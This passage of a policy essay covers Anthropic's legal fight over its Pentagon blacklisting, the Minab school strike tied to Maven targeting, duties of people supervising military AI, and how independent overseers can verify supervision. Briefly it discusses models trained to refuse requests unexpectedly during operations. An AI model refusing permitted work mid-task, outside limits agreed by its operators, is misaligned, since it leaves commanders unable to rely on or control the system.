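1. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of them as "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports. She also blocked the president's government-wide ban on the company and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with it.
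2. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).
3. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considered this likely in late November, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

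According to the Lieber Institute, OpenAI's own agreement with the Pentagon refers to existing policy on human control. Unless such a contract specifies which version of the policy applies, the protection changes whenever the Pentagon rewrites the policy.

Part of Anthropic's case is that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and a manufacturer that believes its product will fail at a task has good reason not to sell it for that task. Anthropic was also open about its restrictions, so the Pentagon was able to buy from another company, which it did. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made a similar point in her dissent, quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). In her view, a company that openly enforces limits on the use of its product does not thereby become a supply chain risk under the law. In asking for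 a rehearing, Anthropic also argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

One argument for giving supervision to the government rather than the company is that voters can remove a government whose defence policy they dislike, but not a company's board. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, gave a more practical reason when he described the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and causing important operations to fail. Judge Lin, however, found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

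How much a private veto matters also depends on the market. If several companies sell comparable models, one firm's refusal causes the armed forces some delay and expense but prevents little. If only one firm has a good enough model, its refusal could stop a use, and the democratic objection to the veto is strongest then.

The timing of a company's refusal matters more than its right to refuse. A company is free to decline a contract, like any business, and a buyer can plan around limits that both sides have accepted in writing. A power to switch the model off during an operation is much harder to defend, because the company cannot see who might die as a result. A company that discovers a dangerous fault should have to tell the commander at once and let the commander decide what to do. Refusals that the company has trained into the model are harder to classify, because the model may decline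 a request during an operation without anyone at the company choosing that refusal. Testers should therefore find out before deployment which requests the model refuses.

Neither of Anthropic's two limits covered the most intensive military use of its model, Claude. Claude was part of Maven, which suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Officers approved the strikes, so the weapons were not fully autonomous.

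### The school in Minab

One of the places struck that day was a school in Minab, in southern Iran, whose entry in the target database was about ten years out of date. Counts of the dead vary, but Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed.

The Pentagon has not publicly explained what happened. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports for CNN that an officer from outside Central Command, which ran the campaign, submitted findings in April, and that Central Command had still not released them in July. In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff that the report would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The report still appears to be unpublished, so the account below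 depends largely on unnamed officials who spoke to journalists.

1. The building changes. A wall had separated it from the naval base since 2015, and it had its own entrances by early 2016, according to a *Washington Post* analysis of satellite images in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Analysts reviewed the site several times, but nobody corrected the database. Whoever was responsible for the entry could have caught the error here.
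2. A warning goes astray. In 2019 an analyst noted the changes in a digital tool that had no link to the target database. A tester could have found this gap by entering a change in one system and checking whether it reached the other.
3. The old database stays in service. It dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. Congress's audit office reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020, but the replacement is years late. The procurement authority could have put this right.
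4. Central Command prepares its targets. It reviewed them before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for target vetting, an optional check on the underlying intelligence. The commander could have ordered it, and a legal adviser could have asked why nobody had.
5. The software raises alerts. Warnings to verify old intelligence again were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. CNN's sources say senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency". The commanders could have dropped the target or asked for a new satellite image.
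6. Reviewers pass the target. Without comparing new images with old ones, they would have had little reason to doubt it, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains. A reviewer who saw the alert could have refused.
7. A crew launches the missiles. They probably saw little more than coordinates, so they could not have caught the mistake.

The error was easiest to catch at the start and hardest to catch at the end. Blaming the launch crew would make them a moral crumple zone, people who take the blame for a failure they had little control over. The same is true of the reviewers, unless the alert also appeared on their screens. But if CNN's sources are right, the senior commanders had both the warning and the power to act on it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, said there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

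The alert was clear and the machine was not opaque, so it is easy to say what the commanders should have known about the data. But they knew only that the intelligence was old, not that the building was a school, and nobody has alleged that a subordinate set out to kill children. Criminal command responsibility therefore fits badly, even though the case against the commanders looks strong. The duty to take feasible precautions and dereliction of duty both fit better.

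Accounts differ on how much AI contributed to the strike on an Iranian school. Semafor's sources blame people. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays a Bloomberg report that investigators found overreliance on AI as well as flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. Both accounts may be right, since relying too much on AI is a human error.

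Engineers could have made the alert harder to bypass by having the platform withhold a target until somebody verified it again or a commander overrode the alert, giving their name and a reason. That would have meant fewer strikes on the first day, a serious drawback at the start of a war. But it would have left a record of who knew what, which command responsibility depends on.

### Duties by role

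The strike also showed the need for someone to keep the target data current. None of the six usual candidates has that job, so the table adds a data owner.

| Role | Duty before the operation | Duty during it | Answers for | Where writers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Learn the system's typical mistakes | Check each case; refuse or abort | Care with what the screen showed | Asaro wants a human judgement before each use of force; Wood does not |
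| Commander | Set the limits, the pace and the number of reviewers | Slow or stop the operation; sign any override of a warning | The result | Sparrow doubts that a commander can fairly answer for a highly autonomous weapon; Schulzke and Wood think people in the chain of command can |
| Legal adviser | Review the system and the rules for using it | Advise on doubtful targets; refer disputes upwards | Sound advice on the known facts | Whether the duty to review new weapons covers software that only advises |
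| Engineer or tester | Test for stale data and unexpected refusals | Investigate faults; retest after changes | Honest results for the tested conditions | The US position holds designers accountable; Small Wars Journal asks how that can work for someone so remote from the strike |
| Procurement authority | Refuse unfit systems; require logs and links between databases | Pay for urgent repairs | Fitness for the purpose | How much review decision-support software needs before purchase |
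| Vendor | Disclose weaknesses; agree any limits on use | Report faults at once | Honest disclosure and keeping the contract | Judges Katsas and Henderson differ on whether open restrictions make a vendor a security risk |
| Data owner | Date every entry and name its source | Withdraw entries that nobody has rechecked | The age and accuracy of the data | Whether people or overreliance on AI did more to cause the Minab strike |

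## Independent oversight of the supervisors

Everyone with duties in that table either works for the organisation that carries out the operation or sells to it. The officer who investigated the Minab strike came from outside Central Command but from within the Pentagon, whose leaders decide when the public may read the findings. Independent oversight has to come from outside the organisation. Five tests show whether a body is independent and whether it can use that independence.

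1. Separate appointment and budget: the people under inspection do not choose the inspectors, cannot dismiss them and do not set their funding.
2. Access to secret material: inspectors decide for themselves which files are relevant and can get them without permission.
3. Technical skill: the staff can read a system's logs and test the software, and do not have to rely on the paperwork about it.
4. Power to stop or correct: the body can order a change, and the organisation must obey unless a court overturns the order.
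5. A duty to report publicly: the body must publish its findings, and the organisation does not have the last word on what stays secret.

Access matters most, because inspectors who cannot see the files have nothing to correct or report.

### Four overseers

Legislators did not design any of the four bodies below to oversee AI. Only the Pentagon's inspector general covers air strikes. The other three oversee surveillance, intelligence and police data, where software does more and more of the sorting.

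| Test | Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Dutch intelligence overseers | Pentagon inspector general | European Data Protection Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate appointment and budget | Partly: a senior judge, funded by the Home Office | Mostly, but short of secure premises | Partly: the president can dismiss the holder | Yes |
| Access to secret material | Yes, with a power to compel | Yes, directly in the services' systems | Partly: the defence secretary can block some inquiries | Yes, at Europol |
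| Technical skill | Partly: an advisory panel | Partly: can hire experts | Partly: audits of data and AI offices | Partly: inspects databases and logs |
| Power to stop or correct | Yes for warrants, weaker after inspections | Yes for some operations, otherwise advice | No: recommendations only | Yes, but lawmakers can change the rules |
| Duty to report publicly | Yes, but the prime minister can withhold parts | Yes, except for state secrets | Partly: some reports stay wholly classified | Yes, with redactions |

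#### Britain: a correct finding withdrawn

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, oversees how about 600 public authorities use covert powers such as phone tapping and informers. His judicial commissioners approve the most intrusive warrants in advance, and his inspectors check afterwards how the authorities used their powers. In 2024 his office (IPCO) authorised more than 300,000 applications and carried out 393 inspections, according to its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). Inspectors now also look for AI used to help prepare applications, analyse the data obtained or manage its deletion, including AI features in ordinary office software. A panel of outside experts advises on technology, but its advice cannot constrain the commissioners' decisions, according to IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel* page.

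The office's weakest point is its funding. The home secretary, who is also responsible for the domestic intelligence service MI5, decides what staff and facilities the commissioner needs. For 2025–26 the office received £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before, although applications for communications data had risen by 31.5% since 2020. The office warned that further cuts would probably mean fewer or shallower inspections, or slower authorisations.

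The power to compel disclosure has worked at least once. In July 2024 the foreign secretary refused to show the commissioner documents that officials had cited in their applications, the first such refusal by any public authority. The commissioner, Leveson, made a formal request under his legal powers, and a new foreign secretary handed the documents over in September.

The case of "Agent X", a violent neo-Nazi who informed for MI5, went worse. MI5 told the courts that it had kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying who its agents are. IPCO (2025) gives a chronology of its own role in the case.

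1. In August 2022 inspectors read the file and concluded that MI5 had in fact disclosed the man's role to the BBC.
2. In February 2023 MI5 saw a draft of their report and insisted that they were wrong.
3. Leveson asked for records made at the time. MI5 had none to offer, but it gave firm assurances and copies of the evidence it had prepared for court.
4. The commissioner's office removed the finding from its report, though it strengthened its criticism of MI5's record-keeping.
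5. MI5 later accepted that the inspectors had been right, and apologised.

A further investigation found "serious and systemic failures" at MI5 and concluded that evidence in the agent's file should have prompted more questions, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026). *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (Lawless, 2026) reports that the government has promised to tighten oversight of MI5.

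The commissioner had access, legal powers and capable inspectors, but still gave up a correct finding because he accepted the service's word. A commander's assurance that officers reviewed every target is the same kind of evidence, although AI was not the deciding issue in the commissioner's case. An overseer should treat a missing record as a sign that the review may not have happened.

#### The Netherlands: strong access, partial power

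The Investigatory Powers Commission (TIB) rules in advance on whether the intelligence services may lawfully use certain intrusive powers, and the Review Committee on the Intelligence and Security Services (CTIVD) checks what the services then do. No other body in the table has a clearer right of access than CTIVD. According to its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025*, its staff work directly in the services' computer systems, and the services' employees must answer their questions, under oath if necessary.

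In June 2026 the CTIVD reported on "bulk datasets", large collections of data mostly about people who are not, and will not become, targets of an investigation. Its *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026) describes several cases in which employees had access to restricted datasets without authorisation or after their authorisation had ended. The committee called this unlawful and published its findings without a secret version or annex.

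The Dutch government's *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets* shows how much depends on the fourth test. In it, the ministers accept that the services' records of who had access to which data are inadequate and promise better ones, but say the level of detail will depend on what is technically feasible. They reject a recommendation to set rules for when the services should judge several datasets together. The committee had argued that investigators can combine the results of separate searches, so the intrusion may be greater than any one dataset suggests. The ministers replied that such rules would put nearly harmless datasets under strict controls. Both arguments are reasonable, but the recommendation was only advice, so the ministers settled the matter in their own favour.

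The committee has binding powers under a temporary law on investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes, in force since July 2024. Before the law passed, a researcher quoted by Radboud University said the committee would be able to halt an operation at any moment if it found something unlawful. But the Dutch government told parliament that, during the first evaluation of the law, the committee could not fully supervise the law's use because it lacked suitable premises. The committee needs secure rooms to read secret files.

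The temporary law lapses on 1 July 2028. The government is preparing a permanent one and plans to create a single oversight body. In October 2026 the CTIVD and the TIB called the bill unbalanced, because it widens the services' powers and erodes safeguards. The committee has also announced an inquiry into the services' use of AI.

#### The Pentagon: findings without orders

US inspectors general work inside the departments they audit but also report to Congress. The president appoints the Pentagon's inspector general with the Senate's consent and can dismiss them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed Robert Storch, who held the post, along with more than a dozen other inspectors general. That September a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. The defence secretary can also block an inquiry into operational plans or intelligence on national security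 grounds, though Congress must receive an explanation.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), done under Storch, found that the Pentagon's central AI office was behind in its governance work. MeriTalk reports that another audit found the AI office had failed to put in place several required controls on the connections between Advana, a data platform, and the 437 other systems it draws on. Technical audits like this could have exposed the missing link between the analyst's tool and the target database before Minab.

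The Pentagon's inspector general can only recommend changes. In June 2026 the office, by then renamed the DoW Office of Inspector General, began checking which of its AI recommendations remained open. According to its *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), some of these recommendations date from a classified August 2023 report on software that processes human language for the intelligence agencies. The public often cannot follow such cases. In January 2026, for example, the DoD Office of Inspector General listed a report on an undersea surveillance system as classified, with no redacted version available.

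#### Europol: an order that lawmakers overtook

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) checks how EU bodies handle personal data. The European Parliament and the member states' governments jointly appoint the supervisor, and the office has its own section of the EU budget. In 2019 the EDPS opened an inquiry into Europol, the EU's police agency, which was storing large amounts of data about people with no established link to crime. The EDPS admonished Europol in September 2020 and, after Europol failed to correct the problem, ordered it in January 2022 to delete the data, as ITPro's *Europol ordered to delete huge cache of unlawfully stored data* reports.

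The order had limited effect. Within months EU lawmakers adopted rules that effectively legalised the practice, and the supervisor called for their removal, according to ITPro's *EU watchdog fights against rules permitting Europol's ‘unlawful’ data practices*. An overseer can therefore correct an agency only as long as lawmakers support its power to do so. A legislature may overrule an overseer, and doing so in public is at least better than an agency ignoring the order in private.

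The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) still inspects Europol. It recently checked whether the agency kept adequate logs of its searches in the Schengen Information System, a shared European police and border database, according to its *Executive summary of the Europol inspection report* (2026). The inspection used a common plan that the EDPS had drawn up with member states. The rules may change again, since the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) covers which data Europol may process about different categories of people. Computer Weekly reports that Europol has been developing AI models for policing since 2021, largely in secret.

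### How an outsider can check that supervision took place

Overseers have five main kinds of evidence about whether a person really supervised a system. Staff can game each of them.

| Evidence | What it can prove | How staff can game it | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-stamped logs | What the screen showed and what the person opened and decided | Shared logins; entries written later | Personal logins; a sealed daily copy |
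| Refusal rates | That reviewers sometimes say no | Refusing a few cases at random | Check whether the refusals were right |
| Review times | That a review was too short to be real | Leaving a file open on the screen | Record which evidence the reviewer opened |
| Blind test cases | How many known errors reviewers catch | Tip-offs; test cases that look different | The overseer picks the cases and the moment |
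| Sampled interviews | What reviewers understood, and who put pressure on them | Coaching; silence out of loyalty | The overseer picks the people and meets them alone |

To show that somebody supervised a strike, a log has to include when the recommendation arrived, how old the underlying data was, which warnings appeared, which images the officer opened and whether a superior reversed the decision. A log that records only "approved, 14:32" is nearly worthless as evidence of supervision. For Minab, a log with these details would show whether the reviewers saw the alert about old intelligence or only their commanders did.

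An organisation can make it hard to rewrite its logs undetected, without giving the logs to its overseer each day. At the end of each day, it runs the log through a hash function, a standard formula that turns any file into a short code. It sends the overseer the code and keeps the log. When inspectors receive the log months later, they run the same formula on it. If anyone has changed even one digit since that day, the codes will almost certainly not match. The method cannot show that an entry was true when somebody made it, but it would expose a record someone invented after a scandal.

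Refusal rates are easy to misread. From 2018 to 2024, British authorities made 872 requests to keep material covered by lawyer–client confidentiality, and the judicial commissioners approved 853 of them, about 98%, according to IPCO's figures. It is not clear from the rate alone whether the commissioners are too lenient or the authorities ask only when they have a good case.

In the earlier example, the software makes 600 recommendations a day, 60 of them wrong. A careful reviewer might refuse 48 recommendations, all of them wrong. A lazy reviewer who refuses 48 at random has the same 8% refusal rate but stops only about five of the wrong ones. An inspector could not tell the two reviewers apart by their refusal rates, but could do so easily by re-examining 20 of each reviewer's refusals.

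Statistics are more useful for spotting sudden changes. The British commissioner's office answers urgent requests for communications data within six working hours. The share of requests marked as urgent more than doubled between 2019 and April 2024, to 25%, and inspections showed that some authorities were misusing the label. After the office raised this with them, the share fell to 18% by November. A rule that lets armed forces skip a review in emergencies would invite the same abuse, so an overseer should count how often they declare an emergency.

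Of the five, only blind test cases measure whether reviewers catch errors. But a unit's own commander, if asked to plant them, has a reason to choose easy ones and to mention the date to reviewers. The overseer should choose the cases and tell as few people as possible, perhaps only the engineer who inserts them into the copy of the system used for testing.

Interviews can reveal things the logs don't record, such as a superior's remark that refusals slow everyone down. They are weak evidence on their own, because people forget and protect their colleagues. In the Agent X case, the official account persisted even though several people at MI5 knew it was false. Interviews work better when they are held within days of the event, with the log at hand, and when people are legally required to answer, as in the Netherlands. The CTIVD also has a channel for current and former employees to report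 suspected wrongdoing, so inspectors don't have to wait until a sample happens to include the right person.

### The secrecy objection

Armed forces and intelligence services object that the details that make a log useful to an inspector would also make it useful to an enemy. A complete record of one strike could reveal which sensor detected the target, how old an image must be before the software raises a warning, and how many targets a headquarters can review in an hour. An enemy who knew this hourly limit could use decoys to overwhelm the reviewers.

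An audit log can itself be a security risk. A 2024 British law regulates how the intelligence agencies search datasets held by other organisations. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office accepts that auditing these searches may be technically impossible or highly undesirable, because the agencies do not want to leave a record of whom they are interested in on another organisation's systems. The agency could keep its own record of each search, but the overseer would then have no outside copy to compare it with.

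One way to protect secrets during outside inspections is to use inspectors with security clearance. British and Dutch inspectors routinely read secret files, so secrecy cannot justify refusing all outside access. But clearance does not guarantee that someone won't leak. In October 2023, Dutch police arrested two people on suspicion of leaking state secrets they had access to through their work for the national counterterrorism coordinator. Every additional reader adds some risk, which is a reason to keep inspection teams small and have them read files on the organisation's premises. The risk is weak grounds for having no inspectors, since the far larger number of employees with access pose the same risk.

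Delaying inspectors' access to logs helps protect current operations. An inspector who reads a log three months after a campaign learns little that would help an enemy avoid upcoming strikes, and the daily code guards against changes to the log in the meantime. The delay has to end on a fixed date, because an organisation that can decide when an operation is over can postpone inspection indefinitely. Inspectors still need security clearance, because some capabilities stay secret for decades.

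Through aggregate reporting, an overseer could publish the annual number of recommendations, median review time, share of refusals and blind test results without naming a target or sensor. The British and Dutch reports show that overseers can describe serious failures of record-keeping and access without endangering an operation. Even so, interface's *Governance of data purchases by European intelligence agencies* reports that in a survey of overseers from eleven democracies, most said they could not report publicly on the scope of intelligence agencies' access to commercial data. Totals can reveal secrets when the numbers are small, as when only one unit uses a system. In that case, the overseer can combine figures from several units or years.

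The replies make a convincing case against a blanket refusal, but they don't settle who decides what is secret. In Britain the prime minister decides, after consulting the commissioner, whether to publish the annual report in full. It would be safer to let the overseer decide and give the government a right to appeal to a judge with security clearance.

### Checks before, during and after an operation

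An outside body cannot approve each strike in a fast campaign, mainly because each approval would take too long. The number of decisions is a smaller obstacle, since Leveson's office handles more than 800 applications on an average day, over twice the number of targets that American forces struck daily in Iran. But most of those applications are fairly simple requests for communications data, and even the urgent ones may take six working hours, by which time a missile launcher will have moved.

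Checks before deployment do not slow the operation. Inspectors can check whether there are enough reviewers for the planned pace, whether the databases are connected and whether the logs work. They can also test a random sample of the data. If 5% of the entries in a target database are badly out of date, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. Such a sample would probably have missed the school in Minab, but it could have shown that the database was unfit for use. The school was struck on the first day of the war, so a check that began with the campaign would have come too late.

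An early check is weak because the system, the enemy and the pace all change afterwards. Overseers may also hear of a new tool too late. In interface's survey, all but one of the delegations said nobody tells them when an agency signs a new contract for commercial data, and none had binding power to delay or block one.

During an operation, an overseer can monitor how commanders supervise the system instead of monitoring the targets. The system could report hourly on the number of recommendations, the median review time and how often commanders bypassed a warning. If a figure crossed a preset limit, the commander would have to slow down, or a named official above the commander would have to accept the risk in writing and inform the overseer.

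It is harder to justify letting the overseer turn the system off. When an overseer halts an unlawful interception, the service usually loses some intelligence, but if it halts an air defence system, people may die within minutes, and an inspector is no better placed than a vendor to know who they would be. The Dutch temporary law moved in this direction for cyber operations by replacing some advance approvals with binding supervision during the operation. There is little experience with the law yet because, according to the TIB, the services used it in only 1.5% of their requests in 2025.

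Inspectors have the most evidence when they check after an incident. Those checks come too late to save anyone killed, but they can still lead to compensation, discipline and repairs before the next strike. For fast operations, inspectors should not wait for an incident, because skipped reviews usually cause no visible harm. Inspectors could draw a random sample of decisions every week and compare the logs with the evidence available at the time.

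An investigation after a disaster also needs a deadline, as the Pentagon's long delay over Minab suggests. A law could require an independent body to publish at least a summary within, say, 90 days, so that the officials whose decisions are in question do not choose the date.

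## The UN technology envoy and what the office may do

The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) advises UN leaders, coordinates UN agencies and brings governments and companies together. It has no power over any state's armed forces, police or intelligence services, so it could not set a deadline for the Pentagon. Its head, Amandeep Singh Gill, still has the title of envoy and speaks publicly about human control of weapons, so outsiders can easily mistake the office for a regulator.

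### From envoy to office

Guterres first proposed a technology envoy in his 2018 strategy on new technologies. In June 2019 his panel on digital cooperation also recommended the post. The panel wanted someone to identify new technological challenges, promote coordination and advise UN leaders, according to ICANNWiki's *Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies*. Guterres set out the envoy's functions in a 2020 road map, and the first envoy took up the post in 2021.

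Gill, an Indian diplomat, became envoy in 2022. He had chaired the Geneva expert group on autonomous weapons, so he already knew the arguments about human control. But the road map his office coordinated mostly covered civilian matters, such as internet access, human rights online and digital public goods. The envoy also had to work "with full respect for the mandates" of other UN bodies, according to UN ODET's *About the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies*.

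In September 2024 states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that includes AI. In it they asked Secretary-General António Guterres to propose an office "to facilitate system-wide coordination, working closely with existing mechanisms", according to the United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 10*. The General Assembly created the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) on 24 December 2024 by resolution 79/258, and it replaced the technology envoy's office on 1 January 2025.

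UN ODET's *A new UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* (2025), a press release, describes the mandate as "strengthened". The main gains were the backing of a General Assembly decision and posts in the UN's regular budget. The envoy's office had been the Secretary-General's own initiative and depended on donors. ODET's subject is also broad, as the UN has no single definition of "emerging technologies". States asked for a name and mandate flexible enough to keep up with technical change, and the name does not rule out weapons.

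### Five functions and no power to command

The Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions (ACABQ), which examines spending proposals for the Assembly, gives the fullest public account of the office's role. The table lists the five functions from ACABQ's *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024), with an example of how ODET could use each one to improve human supervision.

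| Function | What ODET could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Advise the UN's senior leaders on technology trends | Send the Secretary-General a paper on how many targets one reviewer can check in an hour | Make a state act on the paper |
| Act as advocate and contact point for digital cooperation | Urge states in public to log every approval | Obtain the logs |
| Facilitate policy dialogue between governments, companies and others | Invite police forces and camera makers to compare review procedures | Require anyone to come |
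| Strengthen coordination within the UN system | Persuade UN bodies to use one definition of supervision | Instruct a body that prefers its own |
| Support follow-up to the Global Digital Compact | Track what states have done about their commitments on AI | Penalise states that have done nothing |

UN officials told the committee that ODET would focus on "horizontal facilitation and not hierarchical oversight" in its relations with other UN bodies. This means that Gill cannot give orders to the UN's telecommunications agency or its human rights office. None of ODET's five functions includes authority over governments either.

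This excludes four powers that a national overseer may have.

- Inspection: ODET's staff can visit a headquarters to see how officers review targets only if the state invites them.
- Orders: the office can recommend that a border service have two people check each face match, but the service is free to ignore it.
- Access to classified systems: no state has to show ODET the logs of its targeting software. A state could offer to, but ODET would then need security-cleared staff and secure rooms. The Dutch intelligence overseers have had trouble getting suitable premises even with a legal right to the files.
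- Sanctions: if a state breaks a promise about human control, the most ODET can do is criticise it. Binding UN sanctions are a matter for the Security Council, where China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States each have a veto.

The office therefore fails two of the five tests of independent oversight: access to secret material and power to stop or correct. It only partly meets the test of separate appointment and budget. No single government picks Gill, who works for the Secretary-General, but the states whose operations he might want to criticise jointly set his office's budget.

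UN peacekeeping differs from other security operations because the UN runs it. Peacekeeping missions report to the Secretary-General, so ODET's advice on how peacekeepers should supervise AI could become an instruction, but only if the Secretary-General adopted and issued it.

### Staff and money

On 30 November 2024 the envoy's office had 11 positions, two of them vacant. Gill, five staff and three associate experts (junior professionals) held the other nine. Donors had given the office about $5.27 million since January 2021. More than 60% of that came from the European Union and an American charity, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation.

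Guterres asked for $2.69 million and 16 regular-budget posts for ODET in 2025. Ten of the posts would have been new, and the other six already existed but depended on donors. ACABQ advised the Assembly to approve only those six at first and to cut the money for consultants and staff travel by 10%. The Assembly's budget committee followed this advice, according to CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*, which implies that ODET started with six regular-budget posts and less than $2.69 million.

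The original plan was for $3.44 million in 2026. The advisory committee wanted Guterres to reassess the office's structure and justify any expansion in his next budget. It is unclear how much of the plan the Assembly then accepted. The US has meanwhile cut its UN funding heavily, so a big increase seems unlikely.

Even the full amount requested would have been small for an oversight body. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner has several times as much money to oversee covert powers in one country. Six people could follow the research on supervision and organise a good meeting about it, but they could not examine practice in 193 member states, even with access to every government's files.

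#### The charge of duplication

The advisory committee (ACABQ) worried mainly that ODET would duplicate existing work. At least a dozen international bodies work on digital matters, from the World Health Organization to the Office for Disarmament Affairs, and several groups exist to coordinate them, including one set up in 2020 that deals only with AI. When the envoy's office and the UN's economic department surveyed the system in 2021, more than 40 bodies sent in over 500 descriptions of their digital work. The committee called for a comprehensive map of the coordination groups and the gaps between them, to make ODET's role clear.

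UN officials replied that none of these bodies had a mandate broad enough to coordinate the rest or to represent the UN on the Compact. They argued that small delegations, which cannot follow a dozen agencies, need a first point of contact, and that the agencies need an "honest broker". They also said the Compact does not aim to centralise digital work.

The reply is reasonable for digital policy in general. It is less convincing for military AI, where the Assembly has already given the work to the disarmament office and the UN has a research institute on the subject. If ODET published its own papers on targeting, it would compete with both. No UN body is as clearly responsible for police and border AI, so ODET could bring together the bodies that each deal with part of it without repeating their work.

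### What Gill has said about military AI

In October 2026, while in Moscow for a forum on digital technology, Gill told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that states must observe the principles of human control, responsibility and accountability when they use AI in weapons (*Замгенсека ООН призвал к ответственности при применении ИИ в военной сфере*, 2026). He said that commanders are responsible for their own actions and for complying with humanitarian law, and that companies should answer for unsafe products they put on the market.

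Gill also cited the Martens clause, which has been part of the law of war since 1899. Under the clause, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still apply where no specific rule covers a case. He said that any powerful technology raises strong humanitarian concerns and taboos, as nuclear, biological and chemical technologies have.

In the full interview, Kommersant's *«Я не думаю, что ИИ способен уничтожить человечество сам по себе»* (2026), Gill says that states can already rely on existing international norms, including humanitarian law in the military sphere. He probably wants states to apply existing law while they debate new rules. The American and Russian position is that existing law is enough, but Gill's appeal to the Martens clause, whose purpose is to cover gaps in the law, suggests that he disagrees. Guterres has gone further and repeatedly called for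 a binding treaty.

When the interviewer asked about the most serious risks of AI, Gill began with inequality and the loss of cultural and linguistic diversity, then mentioned human rights, human control and accountability, and then jobs. This order is weak evidence of the office's priorities, but it fits UN ODET's description of its own work, which starts with the divide between countries that build digital technology and countries that only consume it.

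None of these statements changes what a commander must do. Commanders already had to comply with humanitarian law, and Gill did not propose a minimum review time or any other test of whether control is real. In the Minab case, for example, he could call on the Pentagon to publish its findings, and journalists and legislators might take up the call. But he has no right to read those findings, and the Pentagon would face no consequences for refusing.

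Advocacy of this kind depends on access, which limits how blunt an envoy can be. Gill was attending the Russian forum for the second year, and he told Kommersant that he valued the chance to meet companies, researchers and ministers there. Unlike an inspector with a legal right of entry, an envoy relies on invitations, and so has a reason to state general principles and avoid naming the states that break them.

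### Who does what at the UN

The Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI, 79/239, on the same day it created ODET. In it, the Assembly affirmed that international law applies at every stage of an AI system's life and asked the Secretary-General for a report. States had previously discussed military AI in smaller groups outside the UN, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA).

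Guterres delivered the United Nations report *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* in June 2025. It focuses on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons, which states discuss in the CCW talks, so it covers decision-support systems such as Maven. The report summarizes what states submitted, "without prejudice to their individual positions", and is not binding on anyone, including those states.

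#### Resolution 80/58 and the Geneva exchanges

In resolution 80/58 of 1 December 2025, the General Assembly called for three days of "informal exchanges" on the report, open to all states, international organisations, the Red Cross, researchers, campaigners and companies. It asked the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) to organise them. According to UNODA, it also had to send "a written factual summary" to the First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security for the Assembly. UNODA's role was therefore to record what states said, and it had no mandate to recommend a rule, even though it is the UN's lead office on military AI.

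The meeting took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. In the agenda, UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the disarmament office first introduces the resolution and Guterres's report, and a recorded video message from its head, Izumi Nakamitsu, follows. She and Gill are both under-secretaries-general, so neither can instruct the other.

Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that many participants worried that the pace of decisions leaves less time for informed human judgement and makes civilian deaths and unintended escalation more likely. Experts described Maven and systems that recommend courses of action to commanders. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people.

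Participants did not agree on any of these. Russia firmly opposed binding measures, and the United States stayed away. Most participants agreed that more talks would be useful, and South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested that states use the following months to prepare options for the Assembly's autumn session. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), a commentary that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished, says there is an opportunity to merge the scattered talks on military AI into one forum, but that this is likely to be difficult because the great powers are reluctant to write rules together.

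A single forum covering both decision support and autonomous weapons would help with human supervision, because an officer may use both in the same operation. But a forum with the same members as the existing ones would have the same disagreements. Starting with something narrow would be more useful, such as agreeing on what a log of a human approval should contain, which even states that oppose a treaty might accept.

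#### UNIDIR's new centre

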